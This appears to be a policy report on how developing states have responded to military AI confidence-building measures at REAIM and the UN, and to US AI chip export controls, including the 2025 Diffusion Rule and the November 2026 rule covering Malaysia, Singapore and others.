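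Ten of the 45 endorsing states are developing states: Chile, Ecuador, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan, Panama, the Philippines, Senegal and Singapore. They are fewer than one in ten of the developing states, while the other 35 endorsers are more than half of the UN members outside the G77. Brazil, Egypt, India, Nigeria and South Africa did not endorse the text. Of the five countries named in the November 2026 chip rule, only Singapore endorsed the text.

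Pakistan is the least expected name on the list, because it has stayed out of the Hague Code and voted against the Angarsk fuel reserve. The A Coruña text would require much less of it. In REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, as the text is called, the endorsers invite states to undertake voluntary CBMs "as appropriate". A state would share information on:

- its national policies, principles and oversight arrangements for military AI
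- its guidelines and methods for legal reviews
- the way it assesses the risks of AI systems

The invitation to share applies only where sharing is consistent with national security. States may also explore visits to facilities, hold joint exercises and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. No state has to disclose which AI systems its army owns, how well they work, what chips they run on or where they have failed. The endorsers encourage each state to keep its own records of incidents but do not ask it to send them abroad.

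With terms this mild, fear of disclosure is unlikely to be why most developing states stayed away. The text even addresses their interests by promoting capacity-building through regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and "technology cooperation", and by recognising "existing asymmetries" between countries. That phrase comes closer to the complaint about unequal access than anything in the company workshop's list. However, the text does not specify what technology anyone would share, so it does not guarantee any particular country access to chips or models.

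RSIS also attributes the fall in support to the summit's delay and to worsening relations between the United States and China and then between the United States and Europe. The summit had been planned for the second half of 2025 and lost momentum when it was postponed. RSIS rejects the idea that talks at the UN drew governments away, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored those talks too. This shows that the two governments did not see the summit and the UN talks as rivals, but a small foreign ministry might still think that after voting at the UN in New York it did not need to sign in Spain.

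A state that did not sign did not necessarily refuse to. If 80 or more states attended, at least 20 of them must have been developing states, so at least ten came without endorsing the text. Their reasons could have ranged from disagreement with the text to delays in a defence ministry. The rise from 35 to 45 endorsers within a few months suggests that some governments needed longer to decide. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, all NATO members, are also missing from the Spanish list.

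The summit also left out some proposals that could have made a larger difference. A commission that the Dutch government set up to advise REAIM made five core recommendations, but RSIS found only two of them in the A Coruña text. The other three called for a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts to spread knowledge. RSIS attributes the absence of the forum and the network to the cost of sustaining new institutions, which fits the low scores delegates gave such bodies at UNIDIR's workshop. But the network might have been the most useful proposal for a country with few specialists of its own.

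In February 2026, RSIS was unsure whether there would be a fourth REAIM summit. Governments now plan to hold one in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. It would be the first in a developing state, and Kenya has already endorsed the A Coruña text. If many more African governments sign in Nairobi than in Spain, that would suggest that the location and host influenced their decisions, though Kenya's lobbying of its neighbours or changes to the text could also explain the increase.

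### Votes at the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea first brought military AI to the UN General Assembly in 2024. Their resolution asked the Secretary-General to gather views from governments and others, and the United States supported it. A year later, they proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva on the Secretary-General's report. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States and Russia both voted against the proposal in the First Committee on 6 November 2025.

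The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025. It also voted on two related texts, one on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, and one on AI in the systems that command nuclear forces. The results in the table come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| Resolution | Yes | No | Abstained | United States | Russia | China |
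|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | No | No | Yes or did not vote |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | No | No | Abstained |
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | No | No | Abstained |

At least 105 developing states must have voted for the resolution on AI in the military domain. Burundi and North Korea voted against it, as did Israel, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

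The United States objected that the talks could lead to a global regime for "centralized control" over AI and over American soldiers, Just Security reports. The resolution provided for a meeting and a factual summary, but nothing binding. The Americans could fairly reply that binding regimes begin this way, and many of the resolution's supporters do want it to lead to one. Brazil makes a similar argument about the Additional Protocol, but the United States is the world's leading AI power.

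The same two governments proposed this resolution and the REAIM summits, yet more than ten times as many developing states supported them at the UN as in A Coruña. Distrust of the proposers is therefore a poor explanation for the short list of signatures in A Coruña. The forum may matter more, since every UN member could help amend the resolution, and Just Security notes a common criticism that processes outside the General Assembly do not involve all states enough. The resolution was also easier to support because diplomats in New York were already in the hall and were voting for talks, while those in A Coruña had to get approval for a list of detailed recommendations.

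Governments split differently in the vote on nuclear command, on a resolution that Mexico introduced. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom joined the United States and Russia in voting no, although the first two later endorsed the A Coruña text, which has no such clause. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted no or abstained. China, India and Pakistan were not among the nine states that voted no, so they must have abstained. All these governments, developing or not, had weapons that the demand would have covered.

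### The Geneva exchanges and what followed

Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the exchanges, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first meeting of their kind under the UN and that the United States did not attend. Experts described how armed forces already use AI, including the Maven system that helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and lead to more civilian deaths.

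Participants discussed responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary information exchanges, but did not reach a consensus. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, though participants largely agreed that further consultations would help. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to prepare next steps for the General Assembly.

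In July, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) described an opportunity to combine the many existing talks in one permanent forum, which could help small delegations that cannot send people to every meeting. The centre thought this would be hard because great powers were reluctant to write rules together. In October, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN was launching an initiative to address fears about military AI.

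The First Committee discussed the subject again the same month. PressAfrik reports that the United States considered the UN the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain. The European Union and the NAM insisted on human control. Pakistan's delegate said that armed forces already used AI to identify targets and warned that, without human control, it could make difficult problems worse.

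States have gone furthest towards binding rules on autonomous weapons, which they discuss separately under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. On 21 November 2026, after negotiating overnight, the members agreed to work towards an accord by 2028. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Because the members decide by consensus, the compromise leaves open whether the accord will be binding. Earlier that week, Russia's procedural objections had forced the chair to cancel several meetings.

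### Are developing states the obstacle?

The UN votes do not suggest that developing states are the main obstacle to CBMs for AI, despite the refusals by Brazil, Egypt and Pakistan in nuclear and missile diplomacy. Five developing states voted against at least one of the three resolutions of December 2025: Argentina, Belarus, Burundi, the Central African Republic and North Korea. The other five states that did so were France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which include four of the five recognised nuclear powers and the leading developer of AI.

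A transparency measure also loses more value when a country with advanced military AI stays out than when another country does. If Ghana publishes its policy on military AI and the United States does not, other governments learn little about the systems most likely to cause a crisis, though Ghana's signature may still help establish a norm.

The charge has more substance at the REAIM summits, where fewer than a tenth of developing states have endorsed the latest text. Even there, the states that did not endorse it blocked nothing, because REAIM does not require every participant's consent. The other governments could have exchanged policies, arranged visits and set up crisis contacts without them.

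Developing states have also often asked for more than CBMs. In 2022 Venezuela submitted a paper on autonomous weapons on behalf of the NAM and some other states, and ten delegations proposed a "roadmap" to a new treaty protocol. The ten included Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay from Latin America, and Nigeria and Sierra Leone from Africa. Puscas cites both papers as examples of states insisting that CBMs must not replace a legally binding instrument. Pakistan argued in 2023 that transparency and CBMs are meaningful as a complement to binding rules.

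The United Kingdom answered that a treaty could not do everything CBMs do, and that states would still need CBMs to put any treaty into practice. Türkiye wanted to proceed step by step and give CBMs priority. These positions are compatible with the NAM's in principle, since nobody in either camp rejected CBMs. The dispute is about whether adopting CBMs, the easier step, makes a treaty less likely. A military power that wants to avoid a treaty could cite its information exchanges as proof that it already acts responsibly.

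In the talks on autonomous weapons, developing states fear that they will get disclosure instead of a ban or legal limits. Opponents of the Angarsk fuel reserve had a similar fear about losing access to enrichment. A promise not to touch existing rights might have reassured a fuel customer, but the states in the weapons talks want new obligations on the armies that have the weapons.

Insisting on a treaty can slow modest measures if governments refuse to agree to them until they get the treaty. Puscas suggests this had already happened to some extent. Some delegates gave only moderate scores to a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, possibly because promoting it would have weakened their case for a treaty. But a government can support both, as Pakistan did by calling for binding rules and later endorsing the voluntary measures in A Coruña.

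Common positions are only a rough guide to what individual developing states want. Argentina helped propose the 2022 roadmap but abstained in a 2025 vote on autonomous weapons. Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nicaragua, all members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), also abstained. Large arms buyers and states in open conflict may want fewer limits on autonomous weapons than the movement's statements suggest.

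None of these military measures affects an export licence. A government can endorse the A Coruña text or vote for talks in Geneva without accepting that the United States should control AI chips, but it would not get any more chips as a result. Russia's November 2026 draft on wider access to civilian AI won fewer than half as many votes as the resolution on military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions on the Russian draft, five more than Russian reports did. Many governments that would support talks on military AI were unwilling to vote for a Russian text on access to the technology.

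## How did developing states receive the US chip rule of January 2025?

A week before President Biden left office, his administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips almost every developing state could buy. Malaysia, which probably had the most to lose, said it would wait and talk to the next administration. Indian officials told reporters anonymously that they were studying the rule. China, American chip companies and policy researchers criticized the rule most sharply, and some of them described the harm to other countries in stronger terms than those countries' own officials did.

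### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but the effect on buyers varied by country.

Companies based in 18 US allies and partners could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The 18 were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 West European countries. None belongs to the G77 or the NAM.

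Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 such countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, adds Myanmar. Apart from China and Russia, all of them belong to the G77 or the NAM, and eight are in Africa.

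That left a middle tier of about 150 countries, including nearly all the remaining developing states. Buyers in these countries could get chips in several ways. The table gives the limits in total processing performance, the US measure of computing power, and in H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then the industry standard.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit in processing performance | Limit in H100s | Counts towards the country cap? |
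|---|---|---:|---|
| Small orders, without a licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country through 2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences after an agreement with the US government | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 | Yes |
| Approved company from any country without an embargo | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company and country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
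| Approved company from the United States or the 18 allies | 7% of the company's worldwide AI computing power in any one country | Varies | No |

US officials would approve ordinary licences by default until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that. The small-order exemption applied to each buyer separately, so thirty universities and hospitals that each ordered the maximum would together have received more computing power in one year than the country's cap allowed in three. The White House expected most orders to qualify for the exemption (*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

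Companies approved by the United States could go well beyond the cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirmed that these companies had separate allowances, and the rule let several of them operate in the same country. The rule therefore set no fixed ceiling on the chips a middle-tier country could host, as long as approved companies owned most of them.

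Approval required companies to meet strict American standards for cybersecurity and physical security and to have a supply chain independent of countries such as China, according to *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Four US departments would review each application. The institution thought it implausible that an Indian company would be approved without assurances between the Indian and US governments. Companies from the 18 allies also had to pass a review, but CSIS points out that their large cloud providers already followed many of the required practices.

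The rule also contained something like a transparency measure. The bureau promised to publish how much of its cap each country had used, and it set out the limits for approved companies three years ahead. Governments could see their cap and how close they were to it, but they had no part in setting it.

### What 50,000 chips would buy

CSIS's figures imply that an H100 counts for about 15,831 units of processing performance, so the cap of 790 million units equals about 49,900 chips. CSIS puts the price of that many chips at roughly $1.25 billion.

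A middle-tier country's cap for the whole three years was probably smaller than one leading training cluster, a large group of chips used together to train one model. The bureau set the limits for approved companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. The limit for early 2026 was 1.899 billion units, or about 120,000 H100s, so this should be roughly what the bureau thought a leading cluster needed in early 2025. The country cap was about 42 per cent of that. By the same reasoning, a leading cluster would need about 320,000 H100s in early 2026, and the cap would be less than a sixth of that.

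Comparing the cap with a real cluster gives a similar result. Takshashila describes the eventual limit of 320,000 chips for an approved company as about three times the size of Colossus, the cluster Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. This implies that Colossus had a little over 100,000 H100s, about twice a country's cap. CSIS puts Colossus at about a third of that size, which would make it smaller than the cap.

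Still, CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s is more than double the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-4. In January 2025, India's information technology minister announced that cloud companies would make more than 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip used for AI, available under the government's AI programme, according to Digital India's *UnionMinister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The programme would have fitted under the cap, and Takshashila notes that chips shipped before 2025 did not count towards it. India's private data-centre plans were much larger.

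The cap would allow the same amount of computing power as chips improved, so CSIS's warning that it would shrink from 50,000 H100s to about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s is misleading. The cap would shrink only relative to the clusters American companies were building, which were growing quickly.

Every middle-tier country received the same cap, whatever its size. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could license no more chips than Malaysia, with about 35 million. The cap was probably irrelevant for most small or poor countries, since few of their companies could spend $1.25 billion on chips by 2027.

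### Security and leadership

The bureau gave security reasons for the rule. US intelligence agencies had assessed that advanced AI could help people with little expertise develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Public reports had identified Chinese companies that used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where the US required no licence. The bureau also argued that any large cluster abroad carried some risk of theft or diversion, even if it belonged to a trustworthy company in an allied country.

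These are good reasons to check buyers, but they do not fully explain why a company that passed every check should stay about a year behind the leading developers. The bureau's safety argument was that the delay would allow time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread around the world. But the delay did not apply to companies in the 18 allied countries, so this argument works only if the bureau was right to trust those countries' export controls much more than other countries'.

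The other aim was to keep the United States ahead in AI. AFP's *US announces new restrictions on AI chip exports* (2025) quotes officials on America's current lead, and Brasil de Fato's *China classifica novas restrições dos EUA às exportações de chips* (2025) reports that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called it essential to keep that lead. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the rule would make it harder for competitors to get around controls through smuggling and remote access, and would encourage friendly countries to use trusted suppliers. The White House wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

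The bureau treated leadership as part of security, citing a 2018 US law under which technological leadership is itself a national security interest. Under that definition, almost any measure that keeps another country behind can count as a security measure. A developing state that suspected the United States of protecting its lead could therefore find evidence in the rule's text.

The text also contained some reassurance. The bureau affirmed US support for the UN's development goals and placed no new restrictions on using American models through apps or online services. An Indian hospital could still use a leading American model, though an Indian company would have had much more difficulty training a rival to it.

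### Objections from researchers and chip sellers

CSIS objected that the rule turned controls aimed at China and a few other countries into limits on most of the world. Governments that had accepted American pressure on China might now worry that the United States could treat them the same way. Supporters of the rule answered that few middle-tier countries were serious competitors in AI and that most AI data centres were already in the United States and allied countries. Harithas replied that telling a country it would never have won is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try".

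India's position was especially awkward. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* pointed out that the United States had put India in the middle tier despite iCET, their partnership on critical and emerging technology. CSIS described the tier as grouping India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland with Yemen.

The favoured group of 18 included no developing states, but it also left out some of America's European allies. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members that had strongly supported US security policy, were excluded, as were Greece and Portugal. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the group, and AFP reported that the EU expressed "concern".

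Chip companies objected to the rule on commercial grounds. Nvidia called it "sweeping overreach", according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025). The president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that the rule could hand important markets to foreign rivals, according to *US Imposes AI Export Curbs* (2025), a report on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. Both wanted to sell more chips, so their concern for foreign customers needs support from independent sources.

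CSIS's figures suggest that few buyers could have switched to Chinese chips quickly. Huawei's best AI chip performed a sixth to an eighth as many calculations per second as Nvidia's most advanced one. China was also likely to reserve most of its output for its own companies, and that output was expected to reach 1.8 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Harithas thought it more likely that middle-tier countries would shift gradually, using up their allowance of American chips while investing in less advanced chips of their own and in open models. Anyone can download the weights of open models, and many of these models came from China. He also expected the Trump administration to keep the rule and probably expand it, which turned out to be wrong.

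The rule would have left some developing states better off. Since October 2023, the United States had required licences for chip sales to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. Buyers there would have gained the small-order exemption and a presumption of approval up to the cap. Malaysia, India and Brazil, which had faced few restrictions, would have lost easy access to chips.

### Malaysia's measured response

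CSIS expected Malaysia to be hit hardest. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis projected that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, nearly half of it suited to the most advanced chips. The American company Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have exceeded the 7 per cent limit. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts. Renting data centres was legal, but it gave Chinese companies the kind of remote access that worried Sullivan, so some of the data centres that offered Malaysia an economic opportunity also raised American security concerns.

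On 13 January 2025, while the US chip limits were still unconfirmed, Malaysia's science minister, Chang Lih Kang, said they would affect the country and "the entire global community" (The Edge Malaysia, 2025). Three days later the deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, said that existing data centres would be unaffected and that the government would wait and see while it consulted companies and the incoming US administration (The Star, *US AI chip export restrictions will not impact Malaysia's existing data centres*, 2025). In February he told reporters that the middle tier meant regulated imports and limited access to advanced chips, but that the United States was not yet enforcing the rule (The Star, *US AI chip export restrictions will not disrupt data centres*, 2025).

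Malaysia also had to answer claims that smugglers were moving Nvidia chips through the country to China. The Star's *Malaysia committed to export controls, denies AI chip smuggling claims to China* (2025) reports that the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, said Malaysia followed multilateral export controls and would not let anyone exploit its position for illegal trade. The word "multilateral" may have mattered, since it did not commit Malaysia to the unilateral American rule. The Edge Malaysia reports that he also said the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, proved that a few countries and large companies no longer monopolised AI. This was the closest he came to complaining of dominance, and he said it while promising to obey export controls.

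In March, Zafrul told the Financial Times that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received. Fidelity's *Nvidia Chip Flows Under Scrutiny As Malaysia Moves To Tighten Regulations* reports that he had set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten data centre rules. In May, his ministry welcomed the news that Washington planned to revise the Diffusion Rule. The Star's *Miti welcomes US move to review AI chip export rules* (2025) quotes the ministry as supporting frameworks that promote "trust, national security and access to tech for responsible nations".

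Malaysian ministers worried about the rule's effects but did not deny that the United States had a right to control its chips. They had good reason to avoid a public quarrel, because companies did not have to comply until May, under a different president who might change the rule. Their restraint therefore does not show that they would have accepted the rule once it cost Malaysia investment.

### India, Brazil, the Gulf and Africa

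On 16 January 2025, unnamed Indian officials said the government was evaluating the rule because it could affect the development of new technologies in India (Rediff Money, *India Assesses Impact of US AI Chip Export Restrictions*, 2025). The ministries of commerce and of electronics were involved (LatestLY, *India Evaluating Impact of Proposed US Restriction on AI Chip Export*). A week later, *Trump, Biden Moves Steer India's AI Policy* (Das, 2025) described policymakers as worried. Das saw diplomacy as the answer to the immediate risk and technology developed in India as the longer-term answer.

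India's response resembled its approach to American supercomputers in the 1980s, when it negotiated for a Cray and built the PARAM. Its plans in 2025 were again both commercial and national. The industrialist Mukesh Ambani had announced a three-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat, which CSIS expected to depend on Nvidia's newest chips. In February a member of parliament asked when 10,000 GPUs for the government's AI programme would arrive. The minister's answer, in Rajya Sabha's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), stressed the government's wish to "democratize the use of technology".

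On-record statements about the rule from Indian ministries are hard to find, so anonymous briefings are the best evidence of the government's first reaction. They show that officials took the rule seriously, but not whether they thought it was unfair.

No official Brazilian reaction has been found either, though one may exist. Brazil had reason to object. Scala Data Centers, which has a large site in São Paulo, had proposed a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" costing more than $90 billion. CSIS thought the rule would significantly undercut the plan, though Scala had not yet raised all the money. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news site, led its report with China's complaint that the rule violated trade principles.

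A CSIS researcher expected the United Arab Emirates to welcome the rule's greater clarity, because the country already needed licences and had spent months negotiating access to American technology. This prediction does not establish what Gulf governments said in public or private. Their later chip agreements with the United States are part of the competition between American and Chinese offers.

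The position of African governments is also unclear. The rule gave 46 of Africa's 54 countries the same cap as India and left the other eight under embargo. For many of the 46, access to electricity and finance probably mattered more than a cap they were unlikely to reach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesigned Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) records 67 public comments on the rule, and researchers could check whether any came from African or Gulf governments.

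### Why the United States withdrew the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised to issue a formal notice and a replacement.

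According to the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, the new administration thought the rule was too burdensome to enforce and would damage relations with middle-tier countries. The institution considered the repeal good for India's strategic autonomy. Foreign discontent seems to have contributed to the repeal, but American companies had also been demanding it, and the new administration had its own reasons to abandon its predecessor's rule. It is hard to say how much the middle-tier governments' quiet diplomacy achieved.

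The United States continued to restrict chip exports after withdrawing the rule. The Commerce Department announced further steps to strengthen chip controls on the day of the withdrawal, and Takshashila reports that it tightened controls on China and other embargoed countries. In 2026 the department confirmed new export rules but denied that it was reviving the Diffusion Rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

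### Malaysia's own permit rule

On 14 July 2025, two months after the United States dropped its rule, Malaysia introduced a control on AI chips leaving or passing through the country. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* sets out the procedure:

1. The exporter checks whether its chips match the specifications in the government's directive.
2. If they do, and the shipment might involve a "restricted activity", the exporter sends the trade ministry an assessment form at least 30 days before the chips leave.
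3. Officials decide whether the exporter needs a permit, which it must then obtain before shipping.

Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the ministry used a "catch-all" clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The clause lets officials control unlisted goods if someone knows or reasonably believes the goods may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The ministry said the directive was needed to stop companies from evading export controls, including American ones.

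Malaysia had used a non-proliferation law to help stop the diversion of AI chips under unilateral US controls. This was a significant step for a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, which had complained about export controls. In 2009 Malaysia had been one of eight countries to vote against Russia's nuclear fuel reserve, whose critics feared for their treaty rights. That vote did not lose Malaysia any investment, but a reputation for smuggling could have lost it access to the chips its data centres needed.

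The directive also suited Malaysia's interests. It gave the United States some help against smuggling but left Malaysian officials to decide who needs a permit. It did not limit how many chips Malaysia could import. Because it covered only exports, transhipment and transit, it also did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that stayed in Malaysia.

### Treaty rights or commercial interests?

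In the reactions on record, officials from Malaysia and India mainly discussed commerce and development, including data centres, investment and the effect on their own AI industries. They did not claim an inalienable right to chips. Malaysia's call for access for "responsible nations" came closest to the peaceful-uses argument, since it implied that a country that controls its exports properly should be able to buy chips. But Malaysia presented itself as a reliable trading partner and did not claim that a promise to it had been broken.

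A government could have made the stronger, principled argument that the United States was restricting buyers it had already judged safe, a complaint close to the charge of dominance. In the nuclear bargain, a state accepts inspections and expects access to civilian technology in return. The Diffusion Rule also offered access in return for meeting inspection and security requirements, but even a company that met all of them had to stay about a year behind the leading developers.

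India had refused to join the NPT because the treaty divided the world into two permanent classes of states. The Diffusion Rule also put India in the lower class, but Indian officials responded by reviewing the rule and giving anonymous briefings. India wanted American chips and a close partnership with the United States, and it could reasonably hope that the next president would change the rule before companies had to comply.

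## How did the five named countries respond to the US chip rule of November 2026?

Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia each responded to the November 2026 chip rule with some form of cooperation, ranging from a promise to comply to an offer of technical talks. Official responses from Thailand and Brazil are hard to find. The rule took effect three days after the Commerce Department released it. By contrast, Malaysia and India could wait out the 2025 Diffusion Rule because companies had four months before they had to comply.

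### What the rule requires

Two of the rule's new licence requirements matter most to the five governments. One covers advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The other covers data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. The table combines the terms from National Law Review and Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The 30 days for shipments already on their way come from WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

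| | Chips for the five countries | Data centres that serve restricted companies |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Sending listed chips or servers to one of the five, or transferring them within it | Knowing that a data centre will supply such companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance |
| Main exemption | Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company, if the monthly reports are filed | Computing used only to recommend products or content, if BIS is told |
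| How officials decide | Case by case, considering US security, the country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement | Case by case |
| Existing business | Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive | Existing services need a licence within 90 days |

A data centre cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because the rule counts linked sites together. Holland & Knight adds that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains advanced models for a Chinese company or supplies them to one. If a data centre can't or won't explain how it checks its customers, US officials will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

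The threshold of about 750 H100 chips is low. Those chips would cost about $19 million at the roughly $25,000 each implied by CSIS's 2025 estimate. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for a modest project, but not enough to train a model that competes with the best American ones.

The exemption for American companies gives critics their best evidence of a commercial motive. A US-owned data centre in Malaysia can import chips without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned competitor has to apply for one. The exporter must report each exempt transaction to the US government, including the parties, their ultimate parent companies, the product and the quantity. The United States can defend the distinction on security grounds, because it can punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. The exemption also covers only the country requirement, so it does not by itself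 let an American-owned centre in Malaysia rent unlimited computing power to Chinese companies.

The rule also affects companies that design their own chips. Whatever the destination, it requires a licence for certain advanced chips if the United States has neither approved nor authorised their designer. A factory that makes advanced logic chips must generally presume that they are controlled data-centre chips. According to National Law Review, the rule removes or narrows several ways of overcoming this presumption when the designer is based in one of the five countries, so such a designer will usually need US approval or authorisation. India got around American limits on supercomputers by building one from components that were easier to buy. If a Brazilian or Malaysian company tried something similar with advanced AI chips, its foreign manufacturer might need an American licence.

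The list of five may grow. Under the rule, the commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). An earlier press report also named Norway and South Africa, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), but the published rule includes neither.

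### When it took effect

WilmerHale explains that the rule would take effect on the day of publication, and the Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* that it published the rule on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* reported that the measures would come into force 90 days after publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, but this is wrong for the rule as a whole.

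The 90-day grace period applies only to data centres that were already supplying restricted companies above the threshold. They must obtain a licence within that time to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Counting from 19 November, their deadline is 17 February 2027. A Malaysian company ordering new chips had no grace period. Companies and governments can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but it remains in effect while the bureau considers their comments.

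### The security case

As the United States tightened its controls on China, four of the five countries became some of the world's largest buyers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as regularly among the top ten importers, ranking well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but appeared free to rent time on them abroad, and data centres in neighbouring countries met that demand.

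According to the article, some chips were probably smuggled to China as well, but a company had little reason to take that risk when it could rent computing power in apparent compliance with the law. Restricting remote access alone could therefore increase smuggling, which helps explain why the rule also restricts chip shipments.

There are few public figures for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. CSIS projected 628 megawatts for ByteDance's leases in Malaysia, but that figure covers one company in one country and does not measure how many advanced chips ByteDance used. The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report of 12 November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity overseas before the new rule arrived. If so, they expected the rule to hurt them, which suggests that they had remote access and valued it.

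The evidence is much weaker for Brazil. Brazil does not appear in the accounts of Southeast Asian imports, and none of the companies that the United States blacklisted a week after releasing the rule was based there. The Commerce Department still put Brazil in the same category of diversion risk as the other four. The department may have unpublished intelligence, but a Brazilian official would have reason to ask for it.

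### The Megaspeed case

The best-known allegations of diversion concern Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore that runs data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies this and says it complies with US export controls.

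In May 2025, American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). In June, Nvidia added Megaspeed to a list of customers it would not supply, and the Justice Department has since taken over a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by US export controls, and officials will refuse it by default.

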